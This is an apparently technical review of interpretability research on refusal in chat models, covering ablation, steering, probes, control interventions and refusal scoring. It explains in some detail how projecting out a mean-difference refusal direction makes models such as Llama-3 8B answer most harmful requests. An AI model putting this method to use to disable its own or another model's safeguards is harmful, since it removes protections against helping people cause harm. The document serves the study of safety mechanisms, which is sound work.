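# Standards of causal evidence for claims that a component implements refusal

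## What the claim says and how refusal is scored

In research on chat models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, refusal means declining to do what a request asks. After a model's general training, developers train it to refuse some requests, mainly so that it will not help people do harm. A typical refusal is an apology followed by a statement that the model cannot help.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal activity of a neural network produces its output. Researchers have searched language models for the parts responsible for refusal, mostly by intervening on a running model. Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its activity with zero, an average or some other chosen value. Activation patching replaces activity in one run of the model with the activity recorded at the same place in another run. Amplification, which many papers call steering, adds to a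 part's activity or scales it up. If refusals vanish after an ablation, or appear after an amplification, the part is evidently involved in refusal. How much it is involved is harder to say, and depends on the exact claim and on how the researchers counted refusals.

### The parts that the claims name

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. This vector is called the residual stream. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google chat model often used in refusal research, it contains 3,584 numbers. Most refusal studies record it at or near the last position before the answer begins.

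Each layer contains attention heads and a block of neurons. An attention head adds a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens to the residual stream at the current position. A neuron computes a single number from the residual stream and adds back a fixed vector scaled by that number. Usage of the term "neuron" varies. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for refusal neurons in ten models that accept images as well as text. It counts any single numerical channel in a layer as a neuron, including the channels of the layer's attention output, which gives about a million candidates per model.

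A direction is a vector of length one, r, in the same space as the residual stream, not a physical part of the model. The activity x at any position has a coordinate along r, given by the dot product x·r. To find a refusal direction, researchers usually average the activity over harmful requests, subtract the average over harmless ones, and scale the result to length one. People use "the refusal direction" to mean a direction that lowers refusal when removed and raises it when added.

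A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of many learned directions, or features, with only a few active at once. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) uses one for Gemma-2-9B-IT that has about 16,000 features, of which about 91 are active at a time. Below, "component" means a head, a neuron, a direction or a feature.

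### Recognising harm, deciding to refuse, wording the refusal

Suppose removing a component makes refusals disappear. The component may have carried the information that the request was harmful, so the model now responds as if the request were harmless. It may have turned that information into a decision to decline. Or it may have supplied only the apology, and the model still doesn't help but words its response differently. The refusal count can be the same in all three cases.

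Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. They extracted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. Adding either direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse. To distinguish their effects, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and had the model reply "No" or "Certainly". On harmless requests, amplifying the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but amplifying the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". They took this to mean that the refusal direction had not changed the model's judgement of the request.

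The second half of that result is weaker than it looks, because a direction that only favours negative words would also leave "No" in place. A reader made a similar point in response to the researchers' forum summary, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The researchers conceded in reply that the plotted "refusal rate" was the rate of "No" answers, and that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal tokens directly without any "true refusal".

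Ablation gives better evidence that recognition can survive the loss of refusal, at least in some models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablated the refusal direction in the open model OLMo-3. Refusal fell from 25% of the test requests to none, while accuracy on moral judgements stayed within two points (0.73 and 0.75). In Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy on moral judgements fell from 0.75 to 0.60 when refusal disappeared. That drop was far outside the range that random ablations produced, so the ablation removed more than a refusal decision.

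The wording of refusals can also change while the model keeps refusing. Gemma-2-9B-IT declines to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), usually with remarks about being a language model. Khindkar and Povarova added to such requests a direction derived from harmful ones. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of terms related to danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same size. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived directions from eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Amplifying any of the eleven raised refusal to about the same degree, but the manner of refusing differed between directions.

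### From "the information is there" to "this implements refusal"

The weakest claim is that information about harm or refusal is present in a component. A component can contain this information but have little effect on refusal, as Foo and Lee (2026) show in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes spoken requests, a single coordinate at an early layer separates harmful from benign requests almost perfectly. Ablating the direction at that layer changed their refusal score by about 0.10, while the same operation at a middle layer changed it by 7.10.

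A component influences refusal if changing it changes how often, or how readily, the model refuses. Khindkar and Povarova set 250 sparse autoencoder features to the levels they have on harmful requests, and the model then refused 8 of 50 ordinary questions, including one about learning Spanish. It answered the other 42, so the result supports little beyond the claim that these features influence refusal.

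*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, calls a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed. The result can depend on which inputs are tested. Joad and colleagues collected requests that Gemma-2-9B-IT refuses, 47 of each kind, and ablated a direction derived from safety refusals. The model then refused none of the requests for help with crime, but it still refused 45% of the requests for things it cannot do and 34% of those that lacked information it needed. On these prompts, the direction is necessary for refusing to help with crime but not for refusal in general. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a paper on what interventions can establish, gives a stricter definition, in which a component is necessary if the output for a specific input would have been different without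 it. A shift in the average is not enough to show this.

Refusal researchers normally call a component sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. A replication of the single-direction experiment, posted on the forum LessWrong and run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, met this standard: adding the refusal direction made the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless requests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines sufficiency more strictly, requiring the behaviour to occur when only that component is active. Adding the direction does not meet this definition, because the rest of the network runs as usual and may contribute most of the effect. Sufficiency and necessity are also separate claims, and a study can establish either without the other. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a patch that changes the output identifies one way to control the behaviour,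 and other pathways may serve equally well.

The strongest claim is that a component implements refusal, meaning that it performs the computation that produces refusals in ordinary runs, without intervention. Showing that a component can change the behaviour is not enough to establish this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues. They patched a direction that combined a part that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output with a part that can change the output but is normally inactive. Patching carried the signal from the first part to the second and changed the answer by a route that the model does not use. The opposite error is also possible. If a model has redundant pathways, a component that it does use may look unnecessary under ablation.

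Refusal papers differ in how carefully they move from showing that a component influences refusal to claiming that it implements refusal. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that their results favour two distinct circuits implementing refusal independently, one for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself. They base this on ablations of the two sets of features, which had different effects at three depths on 10 to 20 prompts per category. For the self-reference features, the judged effect at the main layer was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.55), which is weak evidence of influence. Foo and Lee report larger effects but claim only that their ablations locate where the refusal score depends on a direction. They leave open where the model computes refusal.

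### What a control intervention is for

Any disturbance of a network's activity may change its output, so before attributing a fall in refusals to the removal of a particular direction, one needs to know how far refusals would have fallen if another direction had been removed. A control intervention provides this comparison by applying the same operation, at the same strength, to a random or matched component. When Khindkar and Povarova amplified random features in place of their chosen ones, the model refused none of 150 trials, so even 8 refusals in 50 with the chosen features are evidence of an effect. In their search, Li and colleagues measure the effects of 300 control neurons and accept a candidate only if its effect stands out from that spread.

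Controls can overturn results. Reblitz-Richardson reports that adding a harm direction to Llama-3.1-8B at first flipped 23% of the model's judgements. In a test that matched the size of the addition and included a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped none. Reblitz-Richardson now bases the causal claim on a Qwen model instead.

A single random direction is still a crude control. It can affect the outcome itself. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which tested story continuation rather than refusal, a random direction moved the measured outcome by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at the higher strengths. A random direction can also be too easy to beat. Random directions moved Foo and Lee's refusal score by at most 0.02, while directions fitted between two sets of benign prompts, which have the same sort of geometry but no contrast in harm, moved it by 0.47 on average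 and 1.89 at most. This is probably because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions mostly misses the model's activity, while a fitted direction does not. The real refusal direction moved the score by 7.10, more than any of these controls. An effect of 1 would also have far exceeded the effects of the random directions, but it would have been within the range of the fitted ones.

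### Four ways to score refusal

The oldest scoring method searches each response for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" and counts a refusal if it finds one. This takes little compute and is exactly repeatable, but it can miss refusals and count responses that are not refusals. In the LessWrong replication, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appeared to refuse 15 of 100 harmless requests before any intervention, but all 15 were keyword errors. One request asked the model to categorise a news article but did not include the article. The model said it could not help and asked for the article, and the program matched "can't". After ablation, the model still appeared to refuse 3% of harmful requests, but these were also keyword errors. One answer was counted as a refusal because it contained "illegally", which matched "illegal" on the phrase list.

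Missed refusals may be the larger problem. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compares a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. When the list flagged a refusal, it was right 93% of the time, but it found only 56.4% of the refusals, missing 41 of 94, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. Phrase matching did better in other settings. Joad and colleagues measured 90.0% agreement between phrase matching and human consensus on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them. An audit in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) found 4 errors in 4,500 outputs, though the task used questions with no valid answer and the detector has since been replaced. These error rates do not carry over from one model and prompt set to another. An ablation may also change how a model words its responses, and a fixed list is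 weakest when wording changes.

A judge model reads the whole response and labels it. Some judges are general chat models given written instructions, and others are classifiers trained for the job. In a test by Joad and colleagues, WildGuard, a trained classifier, agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of XSTest responses. That figure excludes responses on which the annotators disagreed. On the full set, with the majority vote as the standard, agreement was 89.5%. Partial refusals are harder to label. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two human annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals.

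Researchers therefore have to choose rules for how a judge scores responses that fall between clear refusal and clear compliance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) publishes its rules, which count a soft deflection with no substance as a refusal, along with an on-topic answer that contains nothing one could act on. A request for missing text counts as ambiguous. Under rules like these, "refused" means something close to "gave no usable help" rather than "declined". Judges' agreement with human raters also varies by language. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), the judge matched native speakers well in most of the Indian languages tested, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.85 to 0.91, but its kappa in Telugu was 0.56.

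First-token scores skip the text altogether. A model assigns every possible next token a number, its logit, and refusals tend to start in a few standard ways. Foo and Lee compare a set R of refusal openers with a set C of compliance openers:

G = log Σ_{t∈R} exp(z_t) − log Σ_{t∈C} exp(z_t)

Here z_t is the logit of token t at the first position of the answer. Qwen2.5-Omni had an average G of 6.85 on harmful requests, which means refusal openers were about 940 times as likely as compliance openers. After ablation the average was −0.25, so the two were close to equally likely. Li and colleagues use a simpler measure, the total probability of the refusal openers. Both measures are quick to compute and sensitive to small effects, so they suit a search through thousands of components.

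G does not measure the answer itself. Foo and Lee's ablation changed G by similar amounts in four models, between 5.6 and 7.7, but the fraction of refusals that became harmful answers was 0.75 in Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.49 in Voxtral, 0.10 in Ultravox and 0.00 in DeSTA2.5. Different starting points may explain part of this variation. Ultravox began at 13.12 and DeSTA2.5 at 8.18, so falls of 7.69 and 6.03 would leave both still leaning towards refusal, although the figures come from separate runs and the subtraction is only a guide. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of G agreed with labels of the full text for 81% of outputs overall, and for 70% of the harmful requests after ablation. G is least reliable near zero, and a successful ablation moves it there. In one case from the LessWrong replication, a request for the first line of a story scored 8.04 on a logit measure of refusal after amplification, but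 the model still wrote the line.

The last common score is a classifier of harmful output, such as the HarmBench classifier behind Foo and Lee's fractions. It labels whether a response provides the harmful content requested. This is often what matters for safety, but a response can be harmless without being a refusal. A model that has stopped refusing and now produces nonsense, or a vague and useless answer, should score as not harmful. On harmless requests, the classifier has little to detect. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tried LlamaGuard-3, a classifier of this type, as a measure of how often fine-tuned Gemma models refuse harmless prompts, and it usually gave lower refusal rates than phrase matching. It gave a higher rate for the base model, 3.2% compared with 0.4% by phrase matching, because that model has had no instruction training and does not use the stock phrases.

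### How the score changes the claim

*Position* (2026) lists "metric sufficiency" among the unstated assumptions of interpretability research. This is the assumption that the behavioural score reflects the property that the causal claim is about. One can check it for refusal by scoring the same intervention in two ways, as Khindkar and Povarova did when they ablated the features tied to questions about the model itself. Refusal fell from 100% to 35% by their phrase-based classifier, but a judge found little change in what the model disclosed. Formal refusals had dropped from 65% of responses to 40%, while deflections had risen from 35% to 50%. The features look necessary for most of these refusals when scored by phrases alone, but the judge's scores suggest that they mainly affect how formally the model declines.

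Li and colleagues made the comparison across all ten of their models. After ablating the neurons they had identified in each model, they divided the drop in refusals as judged by GPT-4o by the drop as measured with a list of 17 phrases. A ratio near 1 means that refusals fell about as much as the phrases did, while a ratio near 0 means that the model lost its stock phrases but mostly kept refusing. They calculated the ratio on two sets of harmful requests, one of 472 and one of 200.

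| Model | Ratio on 472 prompts | Ratio on 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 1.88 | 0.47 |

On the 472 prompts, the ratio ranges from 0.09 to 1.88. The ablation mainly removed stock phrases in the two Qwen3.5 models, as Li and colleagues say, but they think it had some effect on the decision to refuse in the other eight. The search method may have made the removal of stock phrases more likely. It picks neurons by their effect on the probability of refusal openers, so it will find neurons that control the opening words whether or not they control anything else. The paper's main results use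 the judge, so they do not depend on the phrase list.

Gemma-4-31B gives inconsistent results, with a ratio of 0.09 on one set of prompts and 0.97 on the other. Some of this difference could be noise, since the judge's count of refusals fell by only four on the 200 prompts with the lower ratio. But the phrase count fell by 47 on the same prompts, and the gap between those two drops is hard to attribute to chance. The same neurons appear to affect little more than phrasing for one set of requests, but something much closer to the decision to refuse for the other.

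## Correlation: probes and activity differences

A large model has too many neurons and directions to ablate or amplify each one, so researchers usually start by recording the model's activity to find candidates. They run harmful and harmless requests through the model without intervening and look for differences in activity between the two groups.

### Finding a candidate without intervening

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activity. They pick a layer and a token position, record the activity vector x there for a few hundred labelled prompts, and fit weights w and an offset b so that the score w·x + b is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. They usually measure success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

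The other common method, the difference in averages behind most refusal directions, needs no training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed it from a set H of harmful requests and a set B of harmless ones:

μ = (1/|H|) Σ_{t∈H} x(t)  ν = (1/|B|) Σ_{t∈B} x(t)  d = μ − ν  r = d/‖d‖

Here x(t) is the activity on prompt t at one layer and position, d is the difference in means, ‖d‖ is its length, and r is the resulting direction. Each set had 128 prompts. The harmful prompts came from four collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The method has hardly changed since. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) applies it to 450 prompts from AdvBench and 450 from Alpaca.

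In a made-up example, a model's activity consists of two numbers. Two harmful prompts produce (4, 6) and (6, 4), and two harmless ones produce (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 5) and (2, 1), so their difference is d = (3, 4). Dividing d by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). The coordinates x·r are 7.2 and 6.8 for the harmful prompts and 2.2 and 1.8 for the harmless ones, so any threshold between 2.2 and 6.8 sorts all four correctly.

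Suppose that later layers use only the first number when the model refuses, and that the second number reflects only whether the prompt is phrased as a command. The averages lie 5 apart along r. The first number contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 of that gap and the second contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so almost two-thirds of the separation comes from how the prompt is phrased. The averages would be just as far apart if later layers used neither number.

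Probes and mean differences can also disagree about the direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a small model's activity when it refused a question with its activity when it answered wrongly. The paper reports a cosine of only 0.46 between the probe's direction and the mean difference, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. It attributes the gap to topical content in the mean difference.

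A mean-difference direction also depends on the prompts used to build it. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built such directions for a concept other than refusal, whether a prompt announces that the model is being tested. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while those built from different wordings around identical tasks had a cosine of 0.37. Refusal directions come from the same formula, so they may depend as heavily on their prompts.

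### Harmful prompts differ in more than harm

Collections of harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in topic, vocabulary and style. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, measured how much of a probe's success this explains. Their probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training. But classifiers that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to any model, were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%.

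They then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 99.5% of the original AdvBench prompts correctly but only 20.6% of the rewrites, labelling the rest as malicious. Accuracy returned to 96.0% when GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, so the probe had mostly learned how harmful requests are phrased.

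Some probes did far worse than guessing on new datasets. One for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, trained with ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful set and Alpaca as the harmless set, recognised 0.5% of HarmBench's malicious prompts. Such a low score suggests that the probe had learned some difference between the training sets that groups HarmBench's prompts with the harmless ones, perhaps the difference between questions and commands.

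Wording explains only part of probes' accuracy. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts, and tested each probe on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on. The probes' AUC was 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On a second dataset, the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

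Tsatsos trained these probes on base models, so harmful and harmless requests are already fairly separable before developers train a model to refuse. A direction that separates them in the finished chat model is therefore weak evidence of how that model refuses.

### Information that refusal does not use

Even a probe that detects harm itself may rely on information that hardly affects refusal, as Foo and Lee found at the early layer they tested in Qwen2.5-Omni. *Before the Choice* (2026) credits Ravichander and colleagues (2021) with showing that probes can be highly accurate for properties that a model does not need for its task. A standard check on probes is to retrain them on randomly assigned labels and see how much accuracy drops. This catches probes flexible enough to fit anything, a problem that *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns about, but it doesn't show whether the model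 uses the information a probe detects.

Further training on ordinary material, such as the Alpaca dataset, often weakens a chat model's refusals as a side effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that probes could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones after such training. They trained probes on eight chat models and applied them, unchanged, to 138 further-trained versions. At the last token of the request, the AUC was at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The AUC at that token was unrelated to how much refusal had weakened.

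The result was different at the last formatting token before the answer. Cao and colleagues measured the distance between the harm probe's average scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to their spread. Model versions whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others. Separation fell as compliance rose (rank correlation −0.87). Further training disturbs this position in general. A probe for request length kept only 58% and 72% of its separation in the same two groups, but the harm probe's separation tracked refusal much more closely than the length probe's did.

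That makes the final formatting token a better place to look for a component that controls refusal, but it does not show that the probe's direction controls anything. The model computes the first word of its answer at that token, so activity there should reflect a coming refusal whatever caused it. The near-perfect scores at the request itself also warrant caution. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca and a similar set, so some of what survived further training may be the model's representation of phrasing. The pattern held for prompts of matched length and for prompts from other sources, although the probes were weaker on prompts from other sources from the start.

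### Checking candidates by intervention

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features most important to a probe also affect the model's output. They studied deception rather than refusal, instructing Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive while it labeled factual statements true or false. The probe was a direction that separates true statements from false ones. They split the model's activity into 16,384 sparse autoencoder features and ranked these by alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly a small change in the feature would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

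They then ablated sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

| Ablated features | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ablating the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's score three times as far as ablating the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. A smaller intervention does not explain the smaller effect on answers, because ablating the probe-aligned features removed more than twice as much of the activity.

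The title overstates the result. Ablating the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the probe had found something that the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues also selected the most effective set of 16 features from recordings alone, using both how active each feature is and how it aligns with the probe. Ranking by alignment alone failed, and ranking by sensitivity alone did no better. These results all come from one layer of one model.

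Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders in a tiny artificial model whose true features are known. The model compresses 32 synthetic features into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. Bal matched each of the 22 to the most similar direction an autoencoder had learned, then ablated the match. In a good autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matches (9%) were causally inert. The learned feature never became active when the real one was present, so removing it changed nothing. In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, 17 (77%) were inert.

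The experiment does not support the description in Bal's abstract, which presents the 77% as a share of features that pass the usual similarity threshold, a cosine of 0.90. Only about one in nine of the real features had a match above that threshold in autoencoders with the degraded settings, so most of the 17 inert matches would not have counted as recovered. In a rerun with stricter control of numerical error, 3 of the 18 recovered features were inert in the degraded autoencoder (17%) and again 2 of 22 in the good one. In a first trial on GPT-2-small, a real language model, 1 of 7 was inert, with a lower threshold. The samples are small, but they suggest a share nearer 10% to 20% than 77%.

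The two failures in the good autoencoder were almost perfect matches, with cosines above 0.999. In each case the model had stored two real features as opposite ends of one axis. The autoencoder learned a single direction for the axis, and its features can only take positive values, so the learned feature became active for one end and never for the other. The similarity score ignores sign, so it counted both as recovered. When Bal pushed activity along the learned direction with the correct sign, the feature that had seemed inert under ablation appeared in the output.

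Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of the moral information in OLMo-3 affects its decision to refuse. A probe for moral content was 100% accurate at every stage of the model's training, so the information was present. The test used 42 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. It copied activity from one request to the other, but only along a limited number of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. It then measured how far the model's state moved along the refusal direction and along a separate direction for moral judgement, each as a fraction of the movement when all the activity was copied.

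As the number of moral directions copied increased from 1 to 3, 8 and 16, the fraction of the effect reproduced for moral judgement rose from 0.05 to 0.46, 0.59 and 0.66. For refusal, it rose from 0.03 to 0.27, then stayed roughly level at 0.22 and 0.24, so about three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral directions. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal. The first moral direction, along which moral and neutral text varied most, had almost no effect on either measure, so a large difference in activity does not guarantee influence.

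The contrast between the two curves is less certain than their shapes suggest. The interval reported for a related gap between judgement and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39), and the outcome measured is movement along a direction, not a count of refusals. The results also vary by model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions carried 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, so refusal in that model appears to draw on moral information broadly. For GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson reports only correlations on this question. The model's refusal and harm directions have a cosine similarity of 0.977 at the end of the request, but they were computed from overlapping sets of prompts, which nearly guarantees a high similarity.

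### What recordings are good for

Recorded activations can narrow a search with little computation. Arditi and colleagues computed a mean difference for every layer and every formatting token after the request, which would give 160 candidates in a model with 32 layers and five such tokens. They chose among these by ablating and adding each one on separate prompts and measuring the effect on refusal. Their case for the final direction rests on those interventions, so confounds in the original prompts matter less than they would for a probe alone.

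Several checks can improve this screening. A classifier trained only on the text shows how much of a probe's accuracy could come from wording. For autoencoder features, Bal recommends first checking whether a feature is ever active on the relevant prompts, which takes one pass through the autoencoder and would have flagged all the inert matches. Another check compares harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers, so the difference isn't simply between harmful and harmless requests. Cao and colleagues made this comparison within single models and found that, at the final formatting token, activations for the requests a model answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

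Recordings can also rule out a component as what distinguishes refusing from answering, if its activity is the same in both cases. Equal averages are not enough to establish this, because they can hide variation, and a linear probe can miss information that is spread across layers or encoded non-linearly. A component whose activity doesn't vary may still be necessary, because later layers may require its constant output to produce a refusal, which only ablation would reveal.

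## Removing a direction

Most claims that a single direction controls refusal go back to an experiment Arditi and colleagues published in June 2024. They removed a mean-difference direction from models as they ran and counted how many harmful requests the models still refused. Other researchers have since run versions of the experiment on newer models, with results ranging from a complete loss of refusal to almost no effect.

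### The original experiment

The experiment covered 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. For each model, Arditi and colleagues derived candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then used 32 validation prompts of each kind to choose one. They tested the chosen direction on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. No request appeared in more than one set.

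They removed the direction by projection, which subtracts the activity's coordinate along r and leaves a coordinate of zero:

x' = x − r(r·x)

In the earlier two-number example, r was (0.6, 0.8) and one harmful prompt produced (4, 6). Its coordinate along r is 7.2, so the projection subtracts 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.32, 5.76) and leaves (−0.32, 0.24). The harmless prompt at (1, 2) has a coordinate of 2.2 and also ends up at (−0.32, 0.24), so later layers receive the same values for both prompts. In a real model, the projection leaves thousands of other dimensions unchanged, and harmful and harmless prompts may still differ in those.

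Arditi and colleagues applied the projection at every layer and token position, after both the attention heads and the neurons, so no later part of the model received any input along r. In Llama-3 8B, the share of responses containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%. The share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier of harmful text, labelled safe fell from 97% to 15%. The final figures differ because some responses neither refuse nor do harm. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an ablated Llama-3 70B explained that it isn't.

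The effect of removing the direction could depend on the system prompt. On 159 HarmBench requests, Llama-2 70B with the direction removed gave harmful answers to 62.9% without a system prompt, but to only 4.4% with its default system prompt, which includes explicit safety instructions. In Qwen 72B, the system prompt made almost no difference (79.2% without it and 78.0% with it). A low rate of harmful answers can reflect evasion as well as refusal, but the Llama-2 result suggests that a model with the direction removed can still avoid giving harmful answers when its system prompt includes safety instructions.

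### How the choice of direction affects the result

For each candidate direction, Arditi and colleagues used first-token probabilities to measure how strongly the model still leaned towards refusing harmful validation prompts after they ablated the direction. They discarded a candidate if adding it failed to tip the model towards refusing harmless prompts, or if ablating it changed the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by a KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.1 or more. They also discarded candidates from the last fifth of the layers. From the rest, they kept the one whose ablation left the model leaning least towards refusal.

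The rule about late layers guards against a trivial result. Close to the output, a direction may represent little more than the word "I", and removing it would stop the model from starting its usual apology. As a further check, they asked the ablated Llama-3 8B to repeat a standard refusal sentence, and it did.

Arditi and colleagues chose the direction by its causal effect on 32 validation prompts but tested it on new requests, so the fall from 95% to 1% is not a product of fitting the validation prompts. Because they selected the direction this way, the result shows that at least one direction has this effect, but not that a typical difference between harmful and harmless prompts would have it too. They describe the paper as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to extract the direction. When *From Latents to Wires* (2026) applied the same filters to newer models, only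 five candidates qualified in a Qwen model and three in a GLM model.

The filters also partly determine the conclusion. Candidates had to induce refusal on the validation prompts to qualify, so it is less surprising that the same direction can both remove and induce refusal. They also had to have a small effect on harmless prompts, which makes that finding less surprising too. Some of the chosen directions only just qualified. In Llama-3 70B, the average log-odds of refusing harmless prompts after addition were 0.126, and the filter required more than zero. The KL divergence was 0.092 in Llama-2 13B and 0.091 in Gemma 7B, so a limit of 0.09 would have forced a different choice in both.

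A random direction is not quite a like-for-like control, because the refusal direction was selected as the best of a hundred or more candidates and the random one was not. A closer control would put random directions through the same search and test the best one. As a related control, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies a different behaviour, also ablates a direction that failed the selection test, to check whether ablation disturbs behaviour whichever direction is removed.

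Ordinary random controls are still informative, particularly in small models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that ablating up to ten random directions did not change refusal rates at all in Qwen3 8B and 14B. In the 1.7B version, random ablations raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.22 to 0.45. Ablating the mean-difference direction in that model raised compliance to about 0.80, so general disturbance to the model could account for a substantial part of the effect.

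### What to put in place of the removed value

Projection replaces the old value with zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and is not guaranteed to represent a neutral state. For example, if harmful prompts average 8 along r and harmless ones average 3, zero matches neither group. The table gives the average coordinate after several interventions, assuming equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

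| Intervention | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 3 |
| Set to zero (projection) | 0 | 0 |
| Set to the average of all prompts | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Set to the average of harmless prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Resample from all prompts | about 8 or about 3 | about 8 or about 3 |
| Subtract the difference in means | 3 | −2 |

Now suppose the model refuses whenever the coordinate is above 5. Setting the coordinate to zero or to the harmless average ends all refusals. Setting it to the overall average makes the model refuse everything, including harmless requests. Resampling, which copies the value from a randomly chosen prompt, makes the model refuse about half of each group. In all cases the coordinate no longer carries any information about the request, but the refusal rate on harmful prompts is 0%, about 50% or 100% depending on the replacement.

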